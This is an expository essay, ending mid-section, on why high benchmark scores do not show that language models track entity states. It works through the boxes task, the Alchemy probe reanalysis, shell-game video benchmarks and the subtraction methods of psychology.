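# Why high task accuracy does not establish a specific ability: entity tracking in language models and the limits of behavioural evidence

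## Why a score does not name the ability behind it

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Researchers judge such models mostly by benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers, and report the share that a model gets right. People usually want to know whether the model has an ability, such as reasoning or following a story, and the score alone does not establish that. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, express this as M ∧ A → I, where a measurement M supports an inference I only with further assumptions A, which someone has to state and defend. The degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures is called construct validity. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that just over half of the papers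 (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity.

Entity tracking is a convenient ability for examining this problem. It means following how the states of things mentioned in a text change. For example, someone reading a recipe knows, a few lines in, that the eggs are now in the bowl. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, built the best-known test of it, in which objects are put into boxes, taken out and moved between them. They concluded that some models could track entities to a degree, but wrote that their data could not fully establish tracking as the reason for the scores. More recently, *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) analyses how models carry out box operations internally, and *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports the ability in models far smaller than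 those previously associated with it.

### What one boxes item demands

An invented item in the style of Kim and Schuster's test runs as follows.

> Box 1 contains the key. Box 2 contains the cup. Put the coin into Box 1. Move the key from Box 1 to Box 2. Remove the cup from Box 2. Box 2 contains ___

The answer is "the key". To reach it in the intended way, a model has to parse each sentence, treating "put" as adding something to a box and "remove" as taking it away. It has to link the key to Box 1 and the cup to Box 2, and recognise that the key in the fourth sentence is the key from the first. It then has to update the contents by moving the key from Box 1 to Box 2 and removing the cup from Box 2. It also has to keep the contents of Box 2 available while other sentences concern Box 1, though this is easier for a model than for a person listening, since a model can look back at any word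 of its input. Finally, it has to answer in a form that the scoring accepts, which in Kim and Schuster's test meant naming every object in the box and no others.

A model that answers "the cup and the key" may not know what "remove" means, or it may know but have failed to apply it to the cup. The answer does not show which. A correct answer is also ambiguous, because a model can get this item right by naming the last object moved into Box 2, without tracking what the boxes contain.

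A *capacity*, or ability, is something we credit to a system to explain its success on many tasks, as distinct from its score on one. A *task demand* is anything a test requires besides the capacity it is meant to measure. In a test of tracking, these include parsing, remembering and formatting. A *shortcut* is a way of answering items correctly without the capacity, such as the rule about the last object. A *confounder* is a factor that varies with the supposed cause and could produce the effect on its own. If models that track better also read better, reading is a confounder for the claim that tracking raised their scores.

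*Behavioural evidence* comes only from a system's inputs and outputs. *Causal evidence* comes from changing one factor in the training, the task or the model's internals and observing the effect. The two can overlap. A researcher who rewords a test item and sees the answers change has causal evidence about the wording, obtained only from inputs and outputs.

Task demands can hide an ability a model has or make it appear to have one it lacks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this using the distinction in linguistics between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, its expression on one occasion. A model that cannot answer a question in the required format may still assign the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) adds that researchers often give humans and machines the same test under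 different conditions, which makes their results harder to compare.

In an n-back task, a type of memory test, the subject sees items one at a time and reports whether the current one matches the one n places earlier. Gong and colleagues argued in 2024 that GPT-3.5's falling scores on 2-back and 3-back tasks reflected a limited working memory, like that of humans. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, then tested a range of open-source models on the same kind of task and traced the poor performance at least partly to a failure to understand or follow the instructions, rather than to a memory limit.

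### Two causal questions

Kim and Schuster give a similar caveat in their limitations section. They write that with behavioural data alone, it is "difficult to establish a fully causal link between entity tracking capacities and high performance". A high score also requires many other capacities, and they could not rule out that one of these was the main cause of the differences between models. Their example is compositional interpretation, or working out what a sentence means from its words and how they are combined. They cite evidence that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the OpenAI models at the centre of their comparison, also differ in how they generalise compositionally.

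That passage contains two questions which people often run together. What makes this model succeed? And what makes one model score higher than another?

Suppose two pupils take a test of arithmetic word problems in a foreign language. Both add flawlessly, but one reads the language better and so scores higher. Both need addition to solve the problems, but the gap in their scores comes from reading. Similarly, two language models might both need entity tracking and be equally good at it, while differences in sentence interpretation account for the whole gap in their scores. Conversely, two models might get most of their right answers from shortcuts, and the gap between them might still come from the few items that require tracking.

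Answering the questions also requires different experiments. Disabling the tracking mechanism inside one model can help explain why that model succeeds, but may not explain the gap between models. To study the gap, researchers can train two models identically except for one ingredient. They would still need a further argument to connect that ingredient to a capacity.

One remedy is a control item that requires everything the task does except tracking. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025) included such items in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*. In one of their three tasks, three people standing in a line swap places between zero and ten times, and the model says whether one of them is now left or right of another. GPT-3.5, answering without writing out its reasoning, scored 0.95 with no swaps and 0.54 after one swap, close to the 0.52 it would have scored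 by always giving the most frequent answer. Almost all the models were nearly perfect with no updates, which Rezaee and colleagues take to show that the models understand the task and struggle only to follow the updates.

The control supports a somewhat weaker conclusion. An item with no swaps tests whether a model can read the opening description, the question and the answer format, but it contains no sentence about swapping. The control therefore cannot show whether GPT-3.5 misread the first swap or read it correctly and failed to carry it out.

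### An invented example with two unknowns

Numbers make the difficulty plainer. The models and figures that follow are invented. Let c be the chance that a model interprets an operation correctly, and t the chance that it updates correctly, with both the same for every operation. If an item has n operations that matter to the answer, and every one of them has to go right, then

accuracy after n operations = (c × t)ⁿ

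| Invented model | c (interpreting) | t (updating) | One operation | Three operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| D | 0.95 | 0.632 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

Model A reads well and updates less well, and model B is the other way round, but their scores agree at every length. Longer items do not help tell the models apart, because c and t enter the formula only as a product. Using more items would estimate that product more precisely but leave c and t as uncertain as before.

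Suppose a new model scores 0.76 on one-operation items where its predecessor scored 0.60. If the predecessor was C and the new model is A, the whole rise came from better reading, with c going from 0.75 to 0.95 while t, for tracking, stayed at 0.80. If the predecessor was D, the whole rise came from t, which went from about 0.63 to 0.80 while c stayed at 0.95. Both c and t could also have risen, from about 0.77 to about 0.87. A press release announcing better entity tracking would be wrong about the change from C to A, and no one could detect the error from the scores alone.

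Long items magnify small differences in how accurately models interpret operations. Suppose two models both update with t = 0.99, but one interprets operations with c = 0.95 and the other with c = 0.99. After twelve operations, the first scores 0.48 and the second 0.79. A four-point difference in interpretation, which a quick check could easily miss, has produced a 31-point difference in score that looks like a difference in tracking.

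The ambiguity is smaller near the top of the scale. Neither factor can be smaller than the product, so if c × t = 0.99, both c and t must be at least 0.99. A near-perfect score is therefore more informative than a middling one, provided that the formula holds and no shortcut produced the answers.

For a middling score, a second test could distinguish model A from model B. If a test of interpretation alone gives 0.95, then t = 0.76 / 0.95 = 0.80, and the model is A. If it gives 0.80, then t = 0.95, and the model is B. Bean and colleagues recommend a similar method for benchmarks in general, in which the unwanted subtasks are measured separately and the scores are then adjusted. The division relies on two assumptions, and both can fail.

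One assumption is that the abilities combine as the formula says. For a single operation this is partly true by definition, since t can mean the chance of updating correctly once the sentence has been understood. But however t is defined, it could differ between the first operation and the fifth, or between plain sentences and awkward ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar formula, which raises single-step accuracy to the power of the number of steps. The paper states that this formula assumes steps succeed or fail independently and at a constant rate, and that the model never corrects a mistake.

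Sinha and colleagues also found that the constant rate does not hold for many models. They gave each model a dictionary that paired words with numbers and then, turn by turn, a word whose number it had to add to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Accuracy on individual turns then fell, even though the researchers scored each turn by whether the model correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was wrong. The models' own errors were part of the cause. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the earlier conversation, later accuracy dropped further. The Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect. So a constant t may roughly describe one kind of model and badly misdescribe another, which makes it hard to use for comparing them. Sinha and colleagues also report that models did much better at looking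 up numbers or adding them separately than at the combined task. Accumulated errors could explain that, and so could some extra difficulty in doing both at once, which a separate test of either part would not reveal.

The other assumption is that the second test measures only interpretation. Suppose model A, with c = 0.95, fails one interpretation question in ten merely because of the answer format. Its measured c is then 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. Dividing 0.76 by that gives a t of 0.89, so the flaw in the interpretation test makes the model seem better at tracking than its true t of 0.80.

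Writing a test that measures only one ability is also hard. Asking what "remove the cup" does to a box already requires a small update to the box's contents. Asking whether it means the same as "take the cup out" avoids the update, but a model might pass just because the wording is similar.

### Subtracting one task from another

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models. In 1868 the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders tried to time mental operations that nobody could observe directly. Hanover College's *Reaction Time*, a set of course slides, lists his three tasks. In the simple task, one signal always calls for the same response. In the go/no-go task, only one of several signals calls for a response. In the choice task, each signal has its own response. Donders took the go/no-go time minus the simple time as the time needed to identify a signal, and the choice time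 minus the go/no-go time as the time needed to select a response.

The subtraction works only if the longer task is the shorter task plus one operation, with everything else unchanged. Psychologists call this assumption pure insertion. Course slides from the University of Rochester give a counterexample. The go/no-go task sometimes takes longer than the choice task, so the subtraction yields a negative duration for selecting a response. The go/no-go task also involves a choice, whether to respond at all, which the subtraction doesn't account for. According to Sanders, in *Reaction Processes*, psychologists realised only in the late 1960s that nobody had seriously tested Donders' hypothesis in an experiment.

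*Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures* (Sternberg, 2001) describes a test of pure insertion, the assumption that adding an operation to a task leaves the other operations unchanged. The test needs four tasks: a baseline, the baseline plus operation B, the baseline plus operation C, and the baseline plus both. Under pure insertion, B should add the same amount of time whether or not C is present. Sternberg also warns against a similar check that uses only three tasks, the baseline, the baseline plus B, and the baseline plus both. In that design, the total increase always equals the sum of the two steps, because the equality is true by algebra for any data. A test of reading followed by a test of reading plus updating also adds operations in sequence, and arithmetic on the two scores is no evidence that updating left reading unchanged.

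Sternberg's own solution, in *The discovery of processing stages* (1969), was to make operations harder or easier instead of deleting them. If blurring a signal slows people by the same amount whether the response is easy or difficult to choose, that suggests blurring and response difficulty affect separate stages. In his 2001 paper, he extends this reasoning to measures whose parts multiply, as c and t do. He calls a measure pure if it reflects one process and composite if it reflects several. A composite measure can't be interpreted without a rule for how its parts combine, and the researcher usually has to test that rule too.

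Suppose that, for the invented boxes models, c is 0.95 when the operations are worded plainly and 0.80 when they are worded obscurely, and t is 0.95 when updating is easy and 0.80 when it is hard. On one-operation items, obscure wording then lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.76 when updating is easy and from 0.76 to 0.64 when it is hard. Both drops are about 16 per cent, as a multiplicative rule predicts. If the percentages differed, either the rule would be wrong or the wording would also be affecting updating, and the result would not show which. Even a perfect match would give only the ratio between the two values of c, so it would not show whether c started at 0.95 or at 1.

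In 1991 Jacoby devised a method that uses division to separate conscious from unconscious memory, and Sternberg sets it beside Donders' subtraction. People study a list of words and then complete word stems. In one condition they may use any word, including words from the list; in the other they must avoid words from the list. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that conscious memory produces a listed word 0.5 of the time and unconscious memory 0.4 of the time. In the first condition, no listed word appears only if both fail, which happens 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 of the time. In the second, a listed word appears when unconscious memory produces it and conscious memory fails, which happens 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 of the time. Dividing 0.30 by 0.20 cancels the rate of conscious failure and leaves 1.5, the ratio of unconscious failure to unconscious success, which gives a success rate of 0.4 for unconscious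 memory. The method requires the two kinds of memory to succeed independently of each other, an assumption that Sternberg describes as controversial.

Brain imaging researchers borrowed the subtraction method from reaction-time studies. They scanned people during two tasks and attributed the difference in activity to the mental operation that only one task required. Karl Friston and colleagues criticised this practice in *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996). They argued that pure insertion, the assumption behind subtraction, amounts to claiming that the components of a task never interact, and that a factorial experiment, which varies the components in every combination, can test this directly. They ran one on recognising objects and retrieving their names. Retrieving a name did not by itself activate the inferotemporal region, part of the temporal lobe, but it strongly altered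 that region's response to objects. The apparent contribution of name retrieval therefore depends on whether there is an object to recognise, so no single subtraction can measure it. *Are brain functions really additive?* (1999) reports another failure of the method, in which decomposing compound tasks by subtraction gave significantly different results from comparing the individual tasks with a simple baseline.

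Sternberg's discussion of sleep loss offers the closest parallel to the problem with language models. People deprived of sleep do worse on many tasks, and some researchers concluded that sleepiness impairs all cognitive functioning. However, experiments that varied separate stages within a single task suggested that sleep loss impairs identifying the stimulus but not selecting a response. Sternberg suggests that these findings conflict because every task may involve perception, so a purely perceptual deficit would lower performance on all of them. Similarly, tests that ask questions in words all require sentence interpretation, so a model that is better at it could score higher on tracking, arithmetic and memory.

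In a study by Rezaee and colleagues, a change to the task seems to have changed how models solved it, contrary to the assumption of pure insertion. The researchers made a variant of their line task that replaced swaps with shifts, such as a person moving five units to the left. Models that wrote out their reasoning scored higher on this variant, even though it added arithmetic. The researchers read the answers and found that the models added up each person's moves and compared the totals at the end, instead of updating the whole line after every move. Subtracting the score on swaps from the score on shifts would not isolate the effect of the arithmetic, because the models were no longer doing the same task with arithmetic added.

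## Test items that need no tracking: beakers and shell games

On some test items, a model that ignores every change in the text still gives the right answer. If such items are common, high average accuracy is weak evidence of tracking. This problem affected one of the first studies to look for entity tracking inside language models.

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, asked whether models trained only on text represent the situation a text describes. They studied two models, BART and T5, on a data set called Alchemy. Each example lists the contents of seven beakers of coloured liquid, then gives instructions to pour, drain or mix them. If the first beaker holds one unit of green and someone pours in three units of red and stirs, it then holds four units of brown.

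Li and colleagues looked for each beaker's final contents with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a given piece of information off a model's internal activations. They first trained each model to predict the next instruction, then froze it. They then trained the probe to take the activations at the words that introduced a beaker, such as "the third beaker has 3 red", and predict what that beaker held after the instructions. Both models encode the whole text at once, so activations at these early words can carry information about later instructions. The probe was linear so that it could read out a state the model had already computed but not compute one itself.

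The probe correctly predicted the contents of 75.0% of beakers with BART and 75.5% with T5, but only 64.9% with a network that had random weights. Li and colleagues concluded that the models represent changes of state and learned to do so mostly from general text.

### What made up the 76 per cent

Kim and Schuster sorted the Alchemy items by what happened to the beaker. Each instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so most stay unchanged.

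| What the beaker holds at the end | Share of items | What is enough to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The same as at the start | 62.7% | Repeating the opening description |
| Nothing, after holding liquid at the start | 24.9% | Noticing an instruction that empties it |
| Something else | 12.4% | Combining the opening description with the instructions |

At the end, 32.4% of the beakers were empty, but some of those had been empty from the start and already count as unchanged, so the two kinds of easy item together make up 87.6%. A *non-trivial item* usually has an answer that depends on at least one change of state, so copying the opening description fails. Kim and Schuster also exclude the emptied beakers, because an instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker" reveals the answer whatever the beaker held before.

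The probe scored 86.8% on the trivial items and 3.1% on the rest. Weighting each score by its share of the items gives

(0.876 × 0.868) + (0.124 × 0.031) = 0.760 + 0.004 = 0.764

or about 76%, a shade above the published figures. The items that needed tracking contributed less than half a percentage point. A rule that always chose correctly between "unchanged" and "empty" would have scored 87.6%, well above the probe.

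Li and colleagues had reported the 62.7% baseline themselves, and their probe beat it by more than twelve points, but that baseline used only one of the two shortcuts. In their appendix, they also split BART's errors by whether the beaker had changed, and the probe was right for 55.4% of the changed ones. If Kim and Schuster's 3.1% holds for BART, the probe must have got about 81% of the emptied beakers right, and these made up nearly all of its correct answers on changed beakers. The 55.4% would then overstate how well it tracked changes. The probe's wrong answers also all matched one of the shortcuts. In 36.8% of them it gave the beaker's initial contents, and in the other 63.2% it said the beaker was empty.

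The probe recovered the contents of all seven beakers at once in 7.6% of cases for BART and 14.3% for T5, whereas the rule "nothing changed" never did. This result seems harder to explain away, but after a single instruction that empties one beaker, answering "empty" for that beaker and "unchanged" for the other six gets the whole state right.

Li and colleagues also ran a causal experiment, which had a similar weakness. They took the activations for one beaker from a text in which it was drained and inserted them into T5's encoding of a text in which a different beaker was drained. The model's next instruction was then consistent with both beakers being empty 75.4% of the time, compared with at most 37.9% without the insertion. This shows that the activations affect what the model writes. But the inserted activations always came from an empty beaker, so as Kim and Schuster point out, the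 result may show only that the word "drain" affected those activations. Because the experiment used only trivial items, it can't show that the model represents non-trivial states.

The probe reached 96.9% on a second data set, TextWorld, which consists of transcripts of simple text games. Kim and Schuster found that giving the most common answer from the training data, without reading the transcript, scored 88.5% on the same data set. For instance, the chest drawer is in the bedroom in every game.

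### What the reanalysis leaves open

Kim and Schuster wrote that the models' score of 3.1% could be due to the setup or to a true inability to track beakers, and they built the boxes task in response.

The reanalysis removes the evidence for tracking in these models but doesn't provide evidence against it. The non-trivial Alchemy items tend to require arithmetic and knowledge of colour mixing, so a model might follow every pour and still get the total wrong. The probe also used only the encodings of the words that introduced each beaker, and the model might hold the current contents elsewhere or in a form that a linear classifier can't read. When Li and colleagues trained a full BART decoder to write out the final state from the same encoding, it got all seven beakers right 53.5% of the time, against 7.55% for the linear probe. It got none right from a random encoding, so the model's encoding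 held more than the probe found. But a decoder is powerful enough to do some of the tracking itself, and the 53.5% figure combines trivial and non-trivial beakers.

### Cups that look alike

Video tests have a similar problem. In the shell game, someone hides a ball under one of several cups and swaps the cups, and the viewer has to say where the ball is. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (Liu and Lee, 2026) examines how models that take video and text perform on recordings of such games in an existing benchmark, the Perception Test. Some recordings used transparent or visibly different cups, so a model could find the right cup from its appearance alone. A few showed someone lifting the cups at the end.

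Liu and Lee found 189 cup-game clips and kept the 107 without such cues. Google's Gemini-3-Pro scored 36% on these, and 31% on the 65 that had exactly three cups and at least one swap, where guessing gives 33%. For comparison, they report 80% on "the full dataset". This can't be the 189 clips with one question each, because 39 right answers on the filtered clips and a perfect score on the other 82 would give only 64%. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain, but this doesn't affect the near-chance score on the filtered clips.

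They then built VET-Bench, a set of 50 computer-generated cup games and 50 games with face-down cards. The three cups or cards look identical, so only their movement shows which one is the target. Each video has five two-second swaps, so a model sampling one frame per second gets two frames of every swap. In March 2026 Liu and Lee reported that every existing model they tested was near chance, including versions of Gemini, Qwen, Kimi, Ernie and Doubao. On the cups, Gemini-3-Pro scored 34% and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 30%.

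With no swaps, most models were nearly perfect, so they could find the ball and answer in the right format. A single swap lowered their scores sharply. The Gemini-3 models often failed even without swaps because they described swaps that had not happened. When Liu and Lee asked where the ball was at the start of the video instead of the end, these models answered almost perfectly.

Liu and Lee describe the near-chance scores as random guessing, but a fixed rule could produce them too. If each swap involves a randomly chosen pair out of three cups, the ball is equally likely to be under any cup after the first swap. Always answering that the ball is where it started would then score exactly one third, regardless of the number of swaps. Some of the published answers follow this rule. Kimi-K2.5, for example, answered that the cups had returned to their original positions. The shortcut that scored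 62.7% on Alchemy therefore scores no better than chance here, which makes a high score on VET-Bench more informative.

Some newer models do get high scores. *Ask About the Right Moment* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 94% on the cups and 96% on the cards, and that GPT-6.1 scored 100% on both. GPT-6.1 also answered 92.5% of the 107 filtered real clips correctly, and 91.3% when the researchers mirrored them left to right, which makes memorised answers unlikely. The open models they tested remained near chance.

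### Did the remedy produce tracking?

Liu and Lee's own remedy started with Molmo2, an open model whose developers had trained it extensively to follow objects in video. Molmo2 can write out an object's coordinates every half second, but when asked where the ball was, it answered "left" or "right" without writing them, and its accuracy was about chance. Liu and Lee trained it on 300 invented text examples, with no video, to write the coordinates before answering. The training scored only the final answer, so the model learned to read a position off a list of coordinates but got no practice in following cups. Its accuracy rose to 91%.

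This is tracking in a reasonable sense, because with identical cups the only way to write the correct path is to follow the movement. But Molmo2 could already follow objects before this training, and it scored low because it didn't use that ability when answering. The training gave it a new way to reach the answer, but one that worked only on a narrow range of clips. Yang and colleagues found that the trained model scored 32.7% on the filtered real clips, which is chance. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, tested it on shell games that show each swap as a still picture, without continuous movement, and it scored 33.6%.

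Yang and colleagues' remedy more clearly relies on something other than the language model's own tracking. A separate program follows all the cups, while the language model identifies which cup covered the ball when it was hidden and then reads the final position from a text description. With Qwen3-VL-8B, this system scores 100% on VET-Bench. When the researchers gave the model the shuffled video along with the same description, its score on the cups fell to 38%, because it relied on its own reading of the video. The 100% score is evidence about the combined system, since the language model in it cannot follow the cups.

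A model can also learn to answer directly. Liu and Lee trained a small Qwen model on 500 videos with only the final answers, and it never did better than chance. Ye and colleagues trained a newer one, Qwen3.5-4B, on games of varying length and also taught it the ball's position throughout each video. It then scored 100% on VET-Bench with a one-word answer, but 37% on games with 16 swaps. Using probes, they found that the ball's position became readable about one attention layer deeper for every two swaps. After about ten swaps, the model had no layers left. So the model seems to combine the swaps, but only a limited number of them.

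### Reporting scores by number of changes

Ye and colleagues' results for longer games, some of which appear below, show how much a reader can miss by looking at a single score. RecurrentVLM is their modified version of Qwen3.5-4B. Each of its attention layers can reuse its own earlier outputs, so the number of updates no longer depends on the number of layers.

| Model | Cups on video, 5 swaps | Cups on video, 16 swaps | Shells in still pictures, 50 swaps |
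|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning first | 96% | 34% | 40% |
| GPT-6 Sol, reasoning first | 84% | 78% | 97% |
| Molmo2 with Liu and Lee's remedy | 92% | 70% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on the task | 100% | 37% | 38% |
| RecurrentVLM | 100% | 91% | 99% |

Claude Opus 5.5 scores 12 points higher than GPT-6 Sol on games with five swaps, but 44 points lower on games with sixteen. Results from the short games would not have predicted the reversal. If a model had a fixed chance of handling each swap correctly and guessed once it had lost the ball, a score of 96% after five swaps would imply about 88% after sixteen. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 34% after sixteen.

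GPT-6 Sol did better with 50 swaps in still pictures than with 16 on video, which suggests that its errors on video come mainly from misperceiving the swaps and less from failing to update the ball's position. *MET-Bench* (2025), the source of the still-picture games, also has a text version of them, which lets researchers separate the two difficulties further.

Researchers should therefore report accuracy by the number of state changes an item requires, alongside the score that a rule using the known shortcuts gets on the same items. The count should include only changes to the object being asked about. Li and colleagues reported that BART's error rate rose from 11.3% after one instruction to 33.4% after four, but most of the beakers in those averages had not changed. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* avoids this problem by counting only the operations on the box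 that the question asks about.

Trivial and non-trivial items should also be alike in other respects. In Alchemy they were not, because the non-trivial items involved more arithmetic. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) makes such matching possible with a benchmark of variable assignments. Its generator derives several versions of a sequence, with the same number of variables and with assignments in the same places. In the trivial version, every assignment sets a variable to the value it already had at the start, so a model that ignores all the assignments still answers correctly.

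Making a test item depend on the whole input is a weaker safeguard. *Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding* (2026) presents video questions that no small set of frames can answer, including some about how many objects someone has packed. A model has to process the entire video to count the objects, but it can add them up in any order, whereas changing the order of the swaps in a shell game can change where the ball ends up.

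## The boxes task and the explanation its authors could not exclude

Kim and Schuster found that most Alchemy items can be solved without entity tracking, so they set out four requirements for a test that would need it and built the boxes task to meet them.

1. The answers should not follow patterns that are common in ordinary text. Eggs often end up in a bowl, so a model could guess where they are without reading the recipe.
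2. No single word or phrase should settle the answer, as "drain" does for a beaker.
3. Any worked examples or training items should share few words with the test items.
4. A model should not be able to answer by reusing an item it has seen and filling in new object names.

Kim and Schuster generated the items with a program. Each scenario has seven boxes, which hold at most three objects each and start with about two on average. The objects come from a list of 100 common nouns for things that could fit in a box, such as "book", "rock" and "brain". Twelve random operations follow, each possible given the boxes' current contents, so no operation removes a cup from a box without one. The model has to give the contents of every box at the start and after each operation. That makes 7 × 13 = 91 questions per scenario, or about 200,000 over the 2,200 scenarios. To meet the fourth requirement, Kim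 and Schuster made sure that changing only the object names in a training item's opening description could not produce one from the test items.

Kim and Schuster report accuracy by the number of operations that affected the box, rather than as a single average, and they separate the boxes that ended up changed from those that did not. An operation affects at most two boxes, so many questions concern a box that nothing has happened to. If the three kinds of operation are equally common and fall evenly on the boxes, about 38% of the questions are of this kind. A model that only copied the opening description would get all of them right.

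The baseline that models are compared with is strong. It names between zero and three objects at random, but only objects that the text has mentioned in the same clause as the box. In one item, Box 6 starts with a glass and a knife. The glass moves to Box 4 and a guitar arrives from Box 2, so Box 6 ends up with the guitar and the knife. The baseline chooses from the glass, the knife and the guitar. If it first draws a number from zero to three and then that many objects, it is right one time in 12. If it drew from all 13 objects in the item, it would be right one time in 312.

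A smarter rule gets every item right in the basic version. Each sentence names the objects it concerns, and each name belongs to only one object, so a model can find the last sentence that mentions an object and read off where it is. The last sentence about the glass puts it in Box 4, and the last one about the knife is the opening description, which puts it in Box 6. Doing this for every object gives the right answer without working out what any box held between the first and last sentences. The rule respects the order of events, so one could call it a kind of tracking, but it never combines one change with another. Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues (2024) raised a similar concern in *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking*, where they suspected that the dataset was too easy because most of its sentences name the items that move.

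### Five variants

Kim and Schuster also made variants of the task to block particular shortcuts.

| Variant | What changes | Shortcut it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| AltForms | The examples or training items use different objects and wording from the test, such as "Take the furby out of Container A" for "Remove the car from Box 1" | Copying sentence patterns from the examples |
| MoveContents | Some operations move "the contents" of a box without naming them | Looking up each object's last mention |
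| AmbiRef | Objects have adjectives, as in "the blue guitar", but an operation drops the adjective if the box holds only one guitar | Looking up each object's last mention |
| Vocab | Training and test items share no object names | Tying the operations to particular objects |
| NumOps | Training items have at most two operations and test items up to twelve | Memorising how whole sequences turn out |

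In one MoveContents item, Box 2 holds the tea, and an instruction moves the contents of Box 2 to Box 6. This is the last sentence that affects the tea, but it doesn't mention the tea, so a model has to track what was in Box 2 at that point. In one AmbiRef item, Box 0 holds a red guitar and Box 2 a blue one, and an instruction moves "the guitar" from Box 2. Only the contents of Box 2 show which guitar this is.

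MoveContents brings back an old shortcut. Once the contents of Box 2 have moved, Box 2 is empty whatever it held before, so a question about it is as easy as one about a drained beaker. Kim and Schuster had left emptying operations out of the basic version for this reason.

### Scores from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Kim and Schuster gave most models an instruction, two worked examples and an item to complete. GPT-3 and two sizes of Flan-T5, a model trained to follow instructions on about 1,600 tasks, mostly repeated the opening description. As a result, Flan-T5 was nearly always right about boxes whose contents had not changed and nearly always wrong about the rest. GPT-3 got worse even at repeating the description as more operations followed it. Only text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, consistently beat the baseline. Its accuracy fell as the number of operations grew but was still above 25% after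 seven. GPT-4, which they added later, did considerably better, though its accuracy also fell with more operations.

The prompt may have encouraged GPT-3 to copy. The first of its two worked examples contains no operations, so the answer repeats the description word for word. A model that followed this example would copy the description, much as GPT-3 did. The prompt is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the second example has six operations, and versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had further trained on human demonstrations still scored below the GPT-3.5 models.

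Kim and Schuster also tested text-davinci-003 on three of the variants. When the worked examples used different wording from the test, accuracy dropped slightly for boxes with more than two operations. On MoveContents and AmbiRef, the model's accuracy was above the baseline at first but quickly fell towards it.

They then trained T5, a smaller model pretrained mainly on text, on the boxes task itself. It became nearly perfect on the basic version, and new object names lowered its accuracy only a little. When trained on items with at most two operations, it still got more than 45% right on longer sequences. New wording lowered its accuracy much more. T5 stayed above the baseline on reworded items when it was trained on items with up to twelve operations, but not when it was trained on items with at most two.

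A copy of T5 that started from random weights did far worse and almost always answered that the box was empty. Kim and Schuster concluded that T5 needs its earlier training on text to learn the task. Fagnou and colleagues' results make this conclusion look less general. They trained small models, with at most 16 million parameters, on box items. The best standard model gave the contents of every box correctly in 84.6% of items with 32 operations. Kim and Schuster had trained T5 for only one pass through the data, so the random copy may have needed more practice.

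*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* reports more recent scores on a reworded version of the task. The columns give the number of operations on the box in question, and the scores are percentages.

| Model and prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, two examples | 91.5 | 78.6 | 74.3 | 73.3 | 64.0 | 76.8 | 55.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction only | 75.2 | 42.0 | 60.3 | 39.2 | 43.1 | 37.9 | 33.3 |
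| Llama-3.1-70B, bare text | 28.8 | 56.3 | 26.5 | 43.3 | 29.8 | 49.7 | 26.4 |
| CodeLlama-13B, two examples | 20.4 | 37.6 | 12.3 | 23.3 | 12.6 | 16.7 | 8.3 |

After one operation, the same model scores 29% or 92% depending on the prompt. With bare text, Llama also does better after two operations than after one, and better after four than after three, which makes no sense if the scores measure only tracking.

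Empty boxes probably explain the zigzag. Most boxes in this version start with a single object. If each operation usually involves one object, such a box can be empty only after an odd number of operations. The bare text ends with "contains the", which leaves no grammatical way to answer "nothing", and the researchers found that many of CodeLlama's errors were failures to say that a box was empty. With an instruction, Llama's zigzag reverses for the first five columns, as expected if the instruction made "nothing" an easy answer. So the number of operations, which is supposed to measure how much tracking an item needs, also affects what kind of answer the model has to give.

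Llama's 55% after seven operations is about twice text-davinci-003's score, but the boxes in the reworded version also start with fewer objects, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Llama-3.1-70B dates from 2024 and is well behind the best models of 2026. GPT-6 Sol, which scored 97% on shell games with fifty swaps in still pictures, would probably have little difficulty with twelve operations on boxes if it could reason before answering. A near-perfect score would help explain why a model succeeds, but would not show whether interpretation or updating had improved since GPT-3.

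### What tests of compositional interpretation measure

Kim and Schuster's rival explanation is that GPT-3.5 may be better than GPT-3 at compositional interpretation. Researchers usually test this by training a model on some combinations of components and testing it on others. This measures compositional generalisation, which *CompoST* (2025) defines as the ability to interpret new combinations of known components.

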